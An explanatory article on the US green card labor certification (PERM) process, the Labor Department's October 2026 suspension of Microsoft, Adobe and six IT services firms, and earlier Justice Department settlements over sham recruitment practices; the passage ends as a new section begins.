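# The US Labor Department's October 2026 suspension of Microsoft and seven other firms from green card labor certification

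## What is labor certification, and where does it come in getting a green card?

On 8 October 2026 the US Labor Department stopped accepting applications for permanent labor certification from Microsoft, Adobe and six IT services firms (companies that supply technology staff and projects to client businesses), and stopped processing those they had already filed. The suspension applies while the government investigates possible fraud and is not a finding of guilt.

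A green card gives its holder lawful permanent residence in the United States, which allows them to live and work there indefinitely. Most employers who want to sponsor a foreign worker for a green card must first obtain a labor certification, the Labor Department's finding that no suitable US worker is available for the job and that hiring a foreign worker will not harm US workers' pay or conditions. The certification program is called PERM, and Reuters' *US freezes green card applications from Microsoft, major IT firms* (2026) describes it as a common path to permanent residency for foreign technology workers.

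### The H-1B visa and the green card

Labor certification and the H-1B visa, which news reports often mention together, belong to different parts of immigration law. The Labor Department's wage proposal of March 2026, printed in the Federal Register (2026), divides US visas into immigrant visas, for people who intend to live in the country permanently, and nonimmigrant visas, for temporary stays. The H-1B is a nonimmigrant visa for jobs that need a specialized degree. To sponsor a worker for one, an employer files a labor condition application, a set of promises about pay and working conditions, and then petitions the immigration service. Most employers do not have to look for an American first.

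H-1B status normally runs out after six years and does not automatically become permanent residence, but workers can seek a green card while they hold it. Most employment-based green cards require a US employer to offer the worker a permanent job and file on the worker's behalf. Some people can instead qualify through a close American relative, or petition for themselves if their professional record is strong enough, but an ordinary software engineer usually has to rely on an employer.

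### The statutory standard

8 USC 1182(a)(5)(A) bars a foreigner from entering as an immigrant to take up permanent work in certain categories unless the Secretary of Labor has certified two things to the Secretaries of State and Homeland Security. The Labor Department's regulation, in eCFR's *Labor Certification Process for Permanent Employment of Aliens in the United States*, restates them: too few US workers are "able, willing, qualified, and available" at the time and place of the job, and employing the foreigner will not adversely affect the wages and working conditions of US workers in similar jobs.

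Several of these words have narrower meanings than they seem to. "US worker" covers citizens, green card holders, refugees and people with asylum, so an H-1B visa holder who applies for the job does not count. The place means the area within normal commuting distance, for which the regulation sets no fixed limit but gives 20, 30 or 50 miles as examples. A worker can be "qualified" without being the best candidate, so an employer fails the test if an adequate American engineer is available, even if it prefers a brilliant foreign one. The statute requires the American to be equally qualified only when the foreign worker is a teacher or has exceptional ability in the sciences or arts.

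### From wage request to green card

Before labor certification, the employer asks the government what the job should pay, as Ashoori Law's *PERM Timeline* shows. Lawyers and officials still commonly call certification the first step towards an employment-based green card.

This is the **prevailing wage determination**. The employer sends the Labor Department a description of the job, its requirements and its location, and the department sets a wage based on what similar workers in the area earn. In a news release, the Department of Labor (2026) calls this effectively a wage floor. The employer must offer at least that much during recruitment and pay at least that much once the foreign worker starts. At the end of October 2026, the Department of Labor (2026) was processing requests from July and August, a wait of about three months. In March 2026, the department proposed a new calculation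 that would raise the average certified wage by about $14,000 a year, according to the law firm note Barnes & Thornburg's *Yet Another Rule Proposal*.

Next comes the **labor market test**, which the employer runs itself. No official decides anything at this stage. What goes in is advertising, and what comes out is a signed report on who applied and why the employer turned them down. For professional jobs, meaning those that usually call for a bachelor's degree or more, 20 CFR 656.17 prescribes the steps:

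- a job order with the state workforce agency, the public employment office, for 30 days
- advertisements on two different Sundays in the newspaper of general circulation that best suits the job (a professional journal can replace one of them if the job needs both experience and an advanced degree)
- three more methods from a list of ten, which includes job fairs, the employer's own website, other job websites, campus recruiting, trade organizations, private employment firms, employee referral schemes, and radio and television.

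The newspaper rule dates from 2004. An employer that fills all its other vacancies online must still buy two Sunday newspaper advertisements, while posting the job on its own careers page is only one option among ten. The advertisements must name the employer, describe the job and its location well enough to inform applicants, and offer terms no worse than the foreign worker will get. The employer must also post a notice of the application at the workplace for ten business days.

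The employer then reviews the applicants. It may reject US workers only for lawful, job-related reasons, and it may not reject someone for lacking a skill they could learn in a reasonable period of on-the-job training. The job order and the Sunday advertisements must take place between 30 and 180 days before the employer files its application. Because the job order lasts 30 days and the employer must then wait another 30, the test takes at least two months.

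After the test, the employer files the **application for labor certification** on Form ETA-9089, which describes the job, the wage, the recruitment and the foreign worker's qualifications. The employer attests, under penalty of perjury, that the job has been clearly open to any US worker and that it rejected US applicants only for lawful, job-related reasons. A Labor Department certifying officer then grants or denies the application, or opens an audit. The officer decides most cases on the employer's word, because the supporting evidence, including résumés, normally stays with the employer, which must keep it for five years in case the department asks for it.

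The review is the longest of the Labor Department's stages, though it became much shorter in 2026. In January it took 512 days on average, according to figures relayed in the law firm BAL's *United States DOL PWD and PERM processing times as of Feb 9* (2026). By autumn the department reported an average of 360 days for the latest six months and 300 days for the latest 30 days. These averages cover cases the department has just finished, so they are only a rough guide for an employer filing now. With three more months for the wage determination and two for the test, an employer that began in late 2026 and met no complications could expect to wait about 15 months for certification.

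The wait shortened partly because the Department of Labor certified applications faster. Its *PERM Selected Statistics FY2026 Q3* (2026) lists 16,199 certifications between October and December 2025 and 48,811 between April and June 2026. From October to June, the department received 82,234 applications, certified 104,028 and denied 3,879, leaving 120,429 pending at the end of June. Software developers accounted for 22.6% of the certifications, far more than any other occupation.

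Fewer than 4% of those decisions were denials, and on 30 June no cases were waiting in the audit queue. An employer whose advertisements turn up a qualified American is supposed to stop before filing, so those cases aren't counted. The figures therefore don't prove that the department approves applications without proper review, but they do show how heavily the system relies on employers to run the test honestly.

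The worker's **priority date**, which sets their place in the green card queue, is normally the date the department accepts the application for processing. If an employer cannot file, it cannot secure a priority date for a worker this way, so a refusal to accept new applications matters even to workers who are years away from a green card.

A certification expires unless the employer uses it within 180 days to file an **immigrant petition**, Form I-140, with US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), part of the Department of Homeland Security. Unlike the Labor Department, USCIS checks whether the worker has the education and experience the job requires and whether the employer can pay the wage. Approval places the worker in a green card category but does not grant a green card or any right to work. For an extra fee, an employer can use premium processing, which is meant to bring a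 response within 15 business days. *USCIS Processing Delays in 2026*, published by Boundless, a company that sells immigration services, reports that both ordinary and premium cases slowed during the year.

The last step is the **green card application**, which the worker files. Workers already in the United States usually file Form I-485 with USCIS, along with medical and background information, and workers abroad apply for an immigrant visa at a US consulate. The government can approve either application only when a green card is available. Congress limits employment-based green cards to about 140,000 in a normal year, and people born in any one country generally may receive no more than 7% of the total. Where demand exceeds supply, the State Department publishes a monthly cutoff date, and only people whose priority dates fall before it can get their green cards.

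For workers born in India, this queue is by far the longest delay. Mullick (2026), in *US certifies 4,200 fast food jobs for EB-3 sponsorship*, reported in December 2026 that the cutoff date for Indian applicants was in 2014, so those reaching the front had waited about twelve years. Someone who joins now may wait more or less time than that, because the queue moves unevenly.

### A test for a job that someone already holds

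The job advertised in a labor market test is often already filled, though the process looks like ordinary recruitment. The worker the company wants to sponsor is doing the job on a temporary visa, sometimes after several years, and the company advertises it to find out whether an American could do it. In fiscal year 2024, more than 57% of applications were for people already in H-1B status, according to Barnes & Thornburg. The figure does not show how many of them already held the advertised job, since a new employer can sponsor someone who works elsewhere. However, H-1B workers may work only for an employer that has petitioned for them, and the sponsor is usually their current employer.

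Such an employer has little reason to want its advertisements to succeed. The regulation addresses part of this problem. According to the eCFR text, the foreign worker may not interview or consider US applicants, because the beneficiary of the application "can not represent the best interests of U.S. workers". The person who considers them must be the one who normally considers applicants for similar jobs that don't involve labor certification. The employer also generally can't require experience that the foreign worker gained in the job itself, which would be an easy way to exclude everyone else.

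If a qualified American applies for the job, the employer cannot truthfully complete the certification application, so the green card process for that job stops, at least for a time. But the certification rules do not require the employer to hire the applicant or dismiss the foreign worker, who can stay until the temporary visa runs out. (Separate law forbids employers to discriminate against US workers in hiring.) The test therefore controls who may stay permanently, and it can work as written without opening any jobs to Americans.

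On 17 November 2026, the Labor Department proposed to rebuild the labor market test. A law firm's press release, LawFuel's *Labor Department Proposes to Rebuild the PERM Labor Market Test* (2026), says the plan would replace the present menu of recruitment steps with one set required for all occupations, bar certification after certain layoffs, and require employers to file all recruitment records and every US applicant's résumé with the application. Recruitment would have to run for at least 90 days, according to IANS's *US proposes tougher green-card hiring checks* (2026). The résumé requirement would probably change the most, since officers could then check an employer's reasons for rejecting applicants without opening an audit. Comments close on 19 January 2027, and the existing test applies until the department issues a final rule.

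### Routes that need no certification

The certification requirement covers only the second and third employment-based categories, EB-2 and EB-3. EB-2 is for people with advanced degrees or exceptional ability, and EB-3 is for other professionals, skilled workers and some unskilled ones. The first category, EB-1, falls outside the requirement altogether. It has three groups:

- people of extraordinary ability, with sustained national or international acclaim, who may petition for themselves
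- outstanding professors and researchers with international recognition and at least three years' experience, who need an employer's offer
- managers and executives whom a multinational company transfers from abroad, normally after at least a year's work for it there.

EB-2 applicants can also avoid certification by getting a national interest waiver, under which the immigration service requires neither a job offer nor certification. Applicants have to show that their proposed work has substantial merit and national importance, that they are well placed to advance it, and that waiving the usual requirements would, on balance, benefit the country. A leading AI researcher might qualify for this waiver or for one of the EB-1 groups, but a competent programmer at an IT services firm most likely would not.

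Nurses, physical therapists and some people of exceptional ability have a partial exemption called Schedule A. The Labor Department has decided in advance that these occupations are short of US workers, so the employer skips the labor market test and sends its certification papers straight to the immigration service. The November proposal would end this exemption. The department says it no longer has evidence of a nationwide shortage of nurses or physical therapists. Hospital and nursing groups said the change would make recruitment abroad slower and harder, according to *Green card overhaul raises alarm for hospitals recruiting foreign nurses* (Rahman, 2026).

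Workers who don't need certification from the Labor Department still have to wait in the queue. Their priority date is the day the immigrant petition is filed, and they must wait for the cutoff date in their category to pass it.

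## What did the government announce on 8 October 2026?

Vice President JD Vance and Labor Secretary Keith Sonderling announced the suspension at a news conference of the White House's fraud task force in the Eisenhower Executive Office Building. *Trump Admin Questions Microsoft's H-1B Applications After Outage* (Gooding, 2026) reports that four other officials stood with them: Anthony D'Esposito, the Labor Department's Inspector General, who investigates fraud in its programs; Attorney General Todd Blanche; Stephen Miller, the White House deputy chief of staff; and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission. Vance made most of the case against the companies, Sonderling gave the terms of the suspension, and D'Esposito spoke about separate investigations into universities.

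The Labor Department does not appear to have published an order, notice or news release on the October suspensions, so the public record consists mainly of reporters' accounts of what the officials said. When the department suspended Cloudera, a data software company, in May 2026, it did issue a release, *US departments of Labor, Justice announce enforcement actions against Cloudera Inc*. The release gave the length of the suspension (180 days), the law at issue (the Immigration and Nationality Act) and the allegation that Cloudera had favored foreign workers over Americans in hiring. For the eight firms suspended in October, most of these details are missing or rest on a spoken remark.

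### The eight firms

The suspended firms are Microsoft, Adobe, Cognizant, Infosys, Tata Consultancy Services, Wipro, HCL Technologies and Capgemini. Microsoft and Adobe are best known for their own software. The other six are IT services firms. Cognizant is based in New Jersey, Capgemini is French and the remaining four are Indian. The common shorthand "Microsoft and seven IT firms" groups Adobe with the IT services firms.

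Some reports put the number of suspended firms at seven instead of eight. The summary line of Washenko (2026), *US suspends permanent residency program for Microsoft, Adobe and other tech companies*, gives seven, as does a summary attached to one copy of the Reuters story, although the Reuters article itself names all eight. Most likely, someone turned "Microsoft and seven others" into seven. Seven would be correct as a count of firms newly suspended in October, because the department had already suspended Cognizant in September, but neither summary gives that reason. *DOJ and DOL Intensify Enforcement Against Tech Employers* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the number as eight.

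Without a written explanation, outsiders can't tell how the government chose these eight firms. Microsoft was an obvious candidate because it files more applications for labor certification than any other employer, according to Labor Department data cited by Reuters. But the list does not simply follow the size of each firm's foreign workforce. In fiscal year 2026, the six employers with the most approved H-1B petitions were, in order, Amazon, Tata Consultancy Services, Infosys, Apple, Microsoft and Cognizant, according to Outlook Business' *Cognizant caught in crosshairs as US freezes its green card filings*. Four of them are on the list, but Amazon and Apple are not. That could mean investigators had evidence about particular firms, or that officials chose them on other grounds.

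### What the suspension covers

Sonderling said the department would "not accept any new or process any pending" applications for permanent labor certification "involving these companies". Under that wording, pending applications remain undecided, not denied, and the department could resume processing them if it lifts the suspension. A summary attached to an early Reuters report, The Korea Times' *US suspends Microsoft, major IT firms from key green card program* (2026), goes further and describes the government as rejecting both new and pending applications.

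The suspension does not cover H-1B petitions, though many headlines suggested it did. Washenko's summary line, for example, describes the companies as accused of fraud over H-1B visas. WBAP's *Trump Team Cuts Eight Employers Off Green-Card Pipeline As H-1B Crackdown Deepens* (2026) notes that the action does not repeal the H-1B program, and Blake's *Microsoft's 60,000 Worker Buyout Adds to H-1B Visa Uncertainty* (2026) adds that Microsoft can still use it. The eight firms may still petition for new H-1B workers and request extensions for current ones, subject to the usual limits.

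The suspension also applies only to the named employers (Sellers, 2026, *U.S. freezes green card applications at Microsoft, Adobe and more*). A bank that buys technology services from Infosys, for example, can still sponsor its own staff for green cards.

On several other points the officials' reported remarks give no direct answer:

- **Certifications already granted.** Sonderling spoke only of new and pending applications, so an employer with a valid certification should still be able to use it for an immigrant petition, which goes to a different department. When the Labor Department suspended Cognizant in September, The Week's *US suspends Cognizant from filing green cards* (2026) reported that workers with existing certifications faced no immediate effect. The same reading probably holds for October.
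- **Wage requests.** Read literally, Sonderling's statement leaves requests for a prevailing wage determination alone, but an employer would gain little from one if it could not then file.
- **Subsidiaries.** Microsoft owns LinkedIn and GitHub, and no official is reported to have said whether the suspension reaches them. The names themselves were loose at first. The early Reuters report listed "Tata" and "HCL", and Tata is a large group of companies of which Tata Consultancy Services is only one. The later version gave the fuller names.

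Sonderling's word "involving" adds a little to the uncertainty, because it could include more than the applications a company files itself. Morrison Foerster says the suspension covers applications "filed by" the eight companies, which is the more natural reading and the one employers seem to be using.

### The reasons the officials gave

The officials justified the suspension by citing ongoing investigations and complaining more broadly about how technology companies hire.

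Sonderling attributed the suspension of Microsoft and Adobe to "multiple active federal investigations", as quoted by Blake. In the published quotations, he did not say which agencies were investigating, what period they were looking at or which applications they suspected. Morrison Foerster says the department cited active investigations into alleged fraud, willful misrepresentation and misuse of immigration programs for all eight companies. The firm's note does not link to a document for this, and press accounts connect the phrase about multiple investigations only to Microsoft and Adobe. It is therefore reasonably clear that the government says it is investigating those two, but less clear what it has told the public about the other six.

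Vance said that a company places a job notice in "a small-town newspaper", gets no response, and then uses that to justify replacing American workers with foreign ones. Reuters reports that he also described the foreign workers as lower-paid. The newspaper has to suit the job, so a firm that deliberately chose an obscure local paper to advertise a software job in a large city could be breaking the rule. Two Sunday advertisements in the city's main paper would comply, even though few software engineers look for jobs there. Vance did not identify a particular advertisement in his reported remarks, so it is unclear which of these practices he meant.

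The news agencies also report one of his most quoted sentences differently. Reuters quotes him as saying that no American company has "abused the system more than Microsoft", while the Associated Press report, *Trump admin suspends green cards to Microsoft* (Ortutay, 2026), has "used this system more than Microsoft". Microsoft is the largest filer, which supports the claim that it has used the certification system more than any other company, but heavy use is legal. The claim that it has abused the system most would need evidence about how Microsoft and other employers ran their labor market tests, and the government published none with the announcement.

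Vance also compared Microsoft's layoffs with the visas and green cards it had obtained, and Sonderling gave totals for the eight companies' use of foreign workers since 2009. Both men presented these figures as evidence that Americans had lost jobs. Microsoft disputes the comparison. Fraud in labor certification depends on whether an employer told the truth about its recruitment, the job and the worker, so visa and layoff numbers alone cannot establish it.

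Ortutay reports that Doug Rand, who advised the immigration service under President Biden, called the announcement "incoherent". Vance had described H-1B workers as "indentured servants", and Rand replied that blocking their green cards would keep them in that position, because a green card frees a worker to change employers and bargain for higher pay. This objection is strong if the aim is to help foreign workers already in the country, but weaker if the aim is to make them less attractive to hire or less willing to come, since sponsoring employers can offer the prospect of a green card. Ron Hira, a political scientist at Howard University and a longtime critic of the H-1B program, viewed the move more favorably. Sellers reports that he called it very significant and said the government had never enforced the protections meant to stop H-1B hiring from harming American workers.

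The government had also met obstacles in acting on the H-1B program directly. In September 2025, a proclamation imposed a one-time $100,000 fee on new petitions for workers hired from abroad, and the Labor Department started an enforcement drive called Project Firewall. A federal judge struck down the fee in June 2026. In August the administration proposed a replacement fee of $103,265, which was not yet final when the suspensions began. Labor certification, by contrast, is the Labor Department's own decision. This may help explain why a news conference largely about H-1B abuse ended in a measure against green cards, though officials are not reported to have given this reason.

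### How long it lasts

Vance said the suspensions would last "as long as it needs to", according to Reuters, and that the administration wanted the companies to change how they hire. He said the government would deny Microsoft access until the company showed that it was going to "get serious about putting American workers first" (Haddad, 2026, *U.S. suspends Microsoft, Adobe from green card labor program*).

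This leaves it unclear what would end the suspension. If it exists because of an investigation, it should end when investigators either establish violations or find none. If it exists to change hiring, it could continue after an investigation has cleared the company, or end early because the company has promised to recruit more Americans. Vance did not say how many people Microsoft would have to hire, for what type of job or by when, to meet his condition. Cloudera, by comparison, knew in May that its suspension would last 180 days.

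Vance offered praise along with the threat. Gooding quotes him as calling the administration "the biggest boosters of your industry", and he said he wanted Microsoft to keep growing but to employ Americans. Hours later, President Trump was due to present Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, with the National Medal of Technology and Innovation at the White House.

### The university investigations

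At the same event, Vance announced investigations of nine universities. Reuters named five of them: Harvard, Yale, Stanford, Brown and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The universities are accused of misusing J-1 exchange-visitor visas in ways that undercut American wages. J-1 visas are temporary and do not require labor certification, so the university cases are separate from the suspension, although many reports covered the two together.

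D'Esposito said that subpoenas had already gone out. According to The Korea Times, he described a wider inquiry than Vance did, covering foreign influence and improper financial relationships in federally funded research as well as visa abuse. A subpoena compels someone to hand over records or testify and does not mean that investigators have found wrongdoing. The universities received subpoenas, but the announcement did not suspend them from any visa program. The companies did lose access to a program, and it is not public whether they have also received subpoenas.

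Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education, an association of colleges and universities, responded that international students have historically spent about $40 billion a year in the United States. That figure is relevant to what the country might lose if fewer came, but it does not rebut the specific allegations.

### The companies' first replies and the position since

Microsoft said it looked forward to "providing the Administration with additional information". A few days later its president, Brad Smith, told Politico that the government's claim that the company had replaced laid-off workers with foreigners was "completely off base". Tata Consultancy Services declined to comment, and the other six companies did not immediately respond to Reuters. Nasscom, the Indian IT industry's trade body, said that relatively few of its members' workers in the United States seek green cards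 through labor certification. If so, the suspension may affect the Indian firms' daily business less than their place on the list suggests.

In late October, the law firm Mayer Brown called the action unprecedented in Legal 500's *DOL Announces Enforcement Actions Against Employers In H-1B And PERM Fraud Probe* (2026). The description fits the scale, since the government suspended eight large employers together, including the program's biggest user. But suspension itself was not new, as the Cloudera and Cognizant cases show.

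Press coverage suggests the suspension was still in place in November. Gooding wrote that month that Microsoft had used the program until October, and reported no charge, lawsuit or reinstatement. The article was prompted by a post D'Esposito made on X after an outage in Microsoft's Outlook email service. He joked that the company could process 6,000 H-1B applications but found "processing your inbox" harder. The post contained no news of the investigation, but Microsoft could cite it if it ever argued that the Inspector General had prejudged the case.

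The department's main formal step since then has been its 17 November proposal to rebuild the labor market test. The proposal would apply to employers generally and does not determine whether any of the eight firms broke the existing rules.

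## What misconduct is alleged, and what did earlier cases show?

The central allegation is that technology companies run the labor market test so that no suitable American applies, because such an applicant would block the certification. Federal investigators have accused several employers of making the job hard to find or apply for, then reporting that no American was available. The Justice Department has made that case in some detail against Facebook, Apple, Cloudera, OpenAI and Instacart. The government has published nothing comparable about the eight firms it suspended in October 2026.

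### How an employer can make the test fail

An employer can keep Americans from getting an advertised job by making it hard for them to see the vacancy or apply for it, or by not reading their applications.

An employer can keep the job off its own careers page, which is probably the first place an engineer would look for work at a well-known technology company. The Labor Department's rules permit this because the employer's website is one of ten optional places to advertise. Investigators found that OpenAI normally posted vacancies on its external job site but left off the ones it meant to use for certification, according to the Justice Department's *Civil Rights Division Secures Settlement with OpenAI for Discriminating Against U.S. Workers*. OpenAI also advertised positions late at night on the radio, another of the ten options.

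An employer can also accept applications only on paper. People who can apply to a dozen companies online in an evening may not bother to print and mail a résumé, especially if other employers are already competing to hire them. The Justice Department alleged that Facebook, Apple, OpenAI and Instacart, the grocery delivery company, used this practice. Budd (2026) reports in *Delivery Company Pays $5M to Settle Immigration Case* that Instacart took electronic applications for its other jobs, and that the agencies concluded the postal rule kept many US applicants from getting timely consideration.

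Applications may also never reach the employer. In its *Complaint* against Cloudera, a data software company, the Justice Department alleged that a dedicated email address for applications rejected every message from outside the firm.

An employer can do all this and still complete every item on the Labor Department's list of required advertisements. Cloudera used a state job board, a newspaper and a workplace notice, and it typically added a professional journal, an outside job website and a local newspaper. Employers' best defense is therefore that they placed the advertisements the regulation required.

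The government replies that an employer must also search in good faith, in a way that resembles its normal recruiting. The Justice Department cites a 2019 decision from the board that hears certification appeals, and notes that the rules don't prevent a company from using its own website or accepting applications online. A separate application channel can have an innocent purpose. Employers must report how many US workers applied for each certification job and how many they rejected, and a dedicated mailbox makes those applicants easier to count. But this doesn't explain very well why a software company would ask for résumés by post.

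### Three separate legal wrongs

Officials often use the word "fraud" for all of this, but the law distinguishes at least three kinds of violation.

**Fraud on the Labor Department** means getting a certification, or trying to, with statements the employer knows are false. An employer that swore the job was open to US workers, but had arranged never to receive their applications, would have made a false declaration. The government has to show that the employer knew the statement was false, which is hard when carelessness could explain the same facts.

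**Discrimination by citizenship status** is an offense under 8 USC 1324b, which Congress passed in 1986. The law protects US citizens and other people whose permission to work does not expire from being treated worse in hiring because of their status. A company could describe its recruitment accurately to the Labor Department and still violate this law if it gave visa holders an easier route to the job.

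The Justice Department's Immigrant and Employee Rights Section investigates these cases and brings them before an administrative law judge. According to Morrison Foerster, which defends employers in such cases, the statutory penalty for a first offense is $250 to $2,000 for each person the employer discriminated against, and an inflation adjustment more than doubles it. The employer may also owe up to two years' back pay, potentially even to people who never applied because the process discouraged them. For well-paid technology jobs, the back pay can easily exceed the penalty.

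**Violations of H-1B rules** concern the temporary visa and include paying an H-1B worker less than the required wage or failing to keep the public file that documents that wage. They are separate from sham labor market tests for green cards, and a company can commit either violation without the other.

The same conduct can support more than one kind of allegation. In its complaint against Cloudera, the Justice Department accused the company of making a "hollow claim" to the Labor Department that it could find no qualified US workers. But it did not bring a separate fraud count. All three counts alleged that Cloudera discriminated against US workers by deterring them, failing to consider them and failing to hire them.

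### Facebook and Apple

The modern certification cases began in President Trump's first term. In December 2020 the Justice Department accused Facebook of reserving more than 2,600 jobs for temporary visa holders in 2018 and 2019. According to its complaint, the company kept these jobs off its careers website and required applications by post. By the department's count, 99.7% of the jobs drew at most one US applicant each, while comparable jobs on the careers website typically drew a hundred or more. The comparison does not establish why Facebook recruited this way, but it is the clearest public evidence of how much an employer's recruiting methods can determine the result of the labor market test.

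Facebook agreed in October 2021 to pay about $14 million. It maintained that its practices had met federal standards, and no judge decided whether they had.

Apple settled for $25 million in November 2023, under President Biden. Newsday's *Instacart settles federal claims of discrimination against US-born job seekers* (2026) lists the settlement among the earlier technology cases. The Justice Department said that Apple, contrary to its usual practice, had left certification jobs off its external website and required paper applications, and that it had in some cases disregarded electronic applications from its own employees. Apple replied that it had unintentionally failed to follow the department's standard. It came closer than Facebook to conceding the facts, but still denied any intent to discriminate.

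The money took years to reach workers. Stahr (2026), in *DOJ Announces $18.5 Million Back-Pay Distribution*, describes an $18.25 million payout to people whom a large technology company had allegedly deterred from applying, after an investigation that began in 2019. Stahr does not name the company, but it appears to be Apple, because the payout and a $6.75 million civil penalty add up to Apple's $25 million and the settlement dates from 2023, as Apple's does.

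### Cloudera

The investigation of Cloudera started with one person's complaint to the Justice Department. The department notified the company on 10 January 2025, ten days before Trump returned to office, and opened a broader investigation of its own in March. It sued Cloudera on 28 April 2026.

The lawsuit covers at least seven jobs, including product manager and senior staff engineer, with salaries of roughly $180,000 to $294,000. From at least 31 March 2024 to at least 28 January 2025, Cloudera allegedly kept the jobs off its careers page and told applicants to email a résumé for each job to one dedicated address. Emails sent there from outside the company bounced. Cloudera hired no US workers for the seven jobs. In its complaint, the Justice Department reproduced one of the advertisements and the error message that at least one US applicant received. It also quoted Cloudera's cover letters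 certifying that the company had "conducted good faith recruitment" and found no suitable US worker.

The dispute is mainly about intent. The Justice Department accused Cloudera of intentional discrimination when it announced the suit in *Civil Rights Division Sues Cloudera for Excluding U.S. Workers*. Klasko, an immigration law firm that advises employers, suggests in *Avoiding PERM Pitfalls* that the faulty address could have been an oversight. The error message is consistent with either explanation. It came from a Google Group, a shared address whose owner decides who may write to it, and one possible reason it listed was that the group was closed to posting. Someone could have chosen that setting deliberately or never checked it.

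The months that followed are harder for Cloudera to explain. For at least nine months, there was no record of the address receiving any outside résumés for several highly paid jobs, and the department alleges that Cloudera never tried to find out why. The company could have discovered the fault by sending one test message. But a failure to check is weaker evidence of a plan than an internal email would be, and the department quoted no internal discussion of the address.

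Cloudera told the agencies that it withdrew applications and made changes after it learned of a possible problem with the address. The alleged conduct lasted until at least 28 January 2025, eighteen days after the first notice from the Justice Department. If it stopped then, the timing fits Cloudera's account, but Cloudera may also have stopped because investigators had noticed.

On 12 May 2026, two weeks after the lawsuit and before any judge had heard the case, the Labor Department suspended processing of Cloudera's certification applications for 180 days. The department said it might extend the suspension, depending on the Justice Department's investigation. It also warned that it would use the same power against any employer, lawyer or agent under investigation for possible fraud in the program. In October, it used that power against Microsoft and seven other firms.

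Cloudera settled before the 180 days ran out. EconoTimes' *Cloudera Agrees to $2 Million Settlement and Two-Year PERM Halt* (2026) gives 13 October as the date the agreement took effect, and the two departments announced it three days later. The main terms are:

- a fund of $1.4 million for workers who can show that the alleged discrimination harmed them, and a civil penalty of $600,000
- no new certification applications or related job advertisements for 24 months
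- withdrawal of any outstanding application whose recruitment relied on the faulty address
- an independent auditor, if Cloudera resumes certification recruitment during the agreement's three-year term.

Cloudera must also take steps to join SkillBridge, a program that gives service members civilian work experience, and accept five of them each year. This requirement has little to do with a broken email address, which suggests that the government may use such settlements to get companies to take on particular groups of Americans. That could matter for Microsoft, since Vice President Vance has demanded that the company put American workers first.

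The suspension would have expired around 8 November, but Cloudera had already agreed to stay out of the program for much longer. The 24-month halt runs from Cloudera's most recent withdrawal of an application. The agreement does not give that date, so outsiders cannot work out exactly when the halt will end.

The agreement also required both sides to request dismissal of the lawsuit within 20 days, by about 2 November. It records the Justice Department's view that there was "reasonable cause" to believe Cloudera had not considered some applicants but, as EconoTimes' *Cloudera Must Submit Draft PERM Recruitment Policy Within 90 Days* (2026) notes, it contains no ruling on the allegations. Cloudera denies them and says it complied with the law. The headline of Hindustan Times' *H-1B visa crackdown* (2026) quotes the company as saying, "We don't discriminate".

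A week after the October announcement, IANS's *Diaspora group urges Trump to 'preserve' PERM green card route* (2026) described Cloudera's suspension as a test of how long the eight firms might have to wait. The result is discouraging for them, because Cloudera's temporary 180-day suspension became a two-year exclusion through a negotiation. During that negotiation, the company could not file applications and the government had little reason to hurry. But Cloudera's case is a poor guide to the other firms' chances, because the company faced specific evidence that an applicant had tried the advertised address and failed.

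### OpenAI and Instacart

OpenAI and its software subsidiary Statsig settled with the Justice Department on 4 August 2026. The investigation had found that they advertised jobs on late-night radio, took applications by post and left the jobs off the website. The companies agreed to pay $1.2 million in civil penalties and set up a $2 million back-pay fund. They must now post certification jobs on OpenAI's public careers site, accept electronic applications, train staff and submit to monitoring.

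OpenAI disputes the department's findings. It told Claims Journal that it had settled to "resolve the matter and move forward with our PERM program", which it called critical for employees who need immigration support (*OpenAI Settles Worker Discrimination Allegations With DOJ*, 2026). OpenAI did not admit wrongdoing, according to a law firm's account (Chichoni, *DOJ Scrutiny and Settlement*, 2026).

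OpenAI's case involved fewer than ten jobs, so the company agreed to pay more than $350,000 for each. Cloudera's settlement was about $286,000 a job, assuming only seven were involved. Facebook paid about $5,500. Settlements also depend on factors such as salaries and the strength of the evidence, and the Justice Department attributed the size of OpenAI's payment to the harm of losing a chance at lucrative work. Still, the amount paid per job has risen at least fiftyfold since 2021. A company that files thousands of applications would have reason to worry if the department applied a rate close to the newer ones.

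Instacart's case became public on 20 October 2026, after the eight suspensions. The company agreed to pay a $1 million civil penalty and to provide up to $4 million for applicants affected between December 2023 and February 2026, including people it had allegedly deterred from applying. The agencies alleged citizenship discrimination and also national origin discrimination under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces. Instacart said its hiring had complied with the law and that it settled to stay focused on its business, according to Newsday.

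The terms announced for OpenAI and Instacart don't include a ban on certification applications. Cloudera lost access to the program for two years, although OpenAI's alleged conduct was very similar and OpenAI paid more. The agencies have not explained the difference. They may have considered Cloudera's dead email address worse than OpenAI's postal address, because applicants could still reach OpenAI by mail. Cloudera's dispute had also led to a lawsuit before it settled, while OpenAI's had not.

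All five companies settled, and no judge ruled on whether any of them had broken the law. Several large employers used similar methods, which is good evidence that the practice was common. But the law on when a separate recruiting process becomes discrimination is less clear than the government has implied in its announcements.

### Cognizant

In earlier cases the government published its evidence before acting, but it did not do so with Cognizant. Inspector General Anthony D'Esposito announced on X on 8 September 2026 that Cognizant's certification filings were suspended, writing that "Fighting fraud is a TEAM SPORT". ThePrint's *US suspends PERM filings by Cognizant, Cloudera* (2026) quotes another of his posts, "Handcuffs await", which implies criminal prosecution. He did not say whom he expected to arrest or for what.

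The Labor Department had not publicly detailed any allegation against Cognizant or said it had found wrongdoing, according to Upstox's *US suspends Cognizant's green-card, H-1B processing amid fraud probe* (2026). Neither Upstox nor ThePrint published a reply from the company.

D'Esposito also wrote that "H1-B processing" was suspended for Cognizant and Cloudera. If so, Cognizant was worse off than firms that lost only labor certification in October. His post is unclear because the Labor Department handles the employer's labor condition application, while the immigration service decides the H-1B petition. He may have meant only the application. ThePrint, which used a report from the news agency PTI, mentioned only a suspension of certification filings, and neither outlet cited an official order.

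The posts brought calls for action against other companies. One user on X urged D'Esposito to investigate "all WITCH companies", a pejorative acronym for Wipro, Infosys, Tata Consultancy Services, Cognizant or Capgemini, and HCL. D'Esposito answered with a post that began "It's not just…". A month later, the government announced suspensions covering all of these companies, including both Cognizant and Capgemini. They are among the largest and best-known IT services firms, and any review of the industry would start with them, so the overlap does not mean that officials took their list from social media. But without published evidence about each firm, it is difficult to rule out that some are on the list because of the kind of company they are.

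### The wider campaign

The certification cases are one part of a broader campaign, and its parts have different targets.

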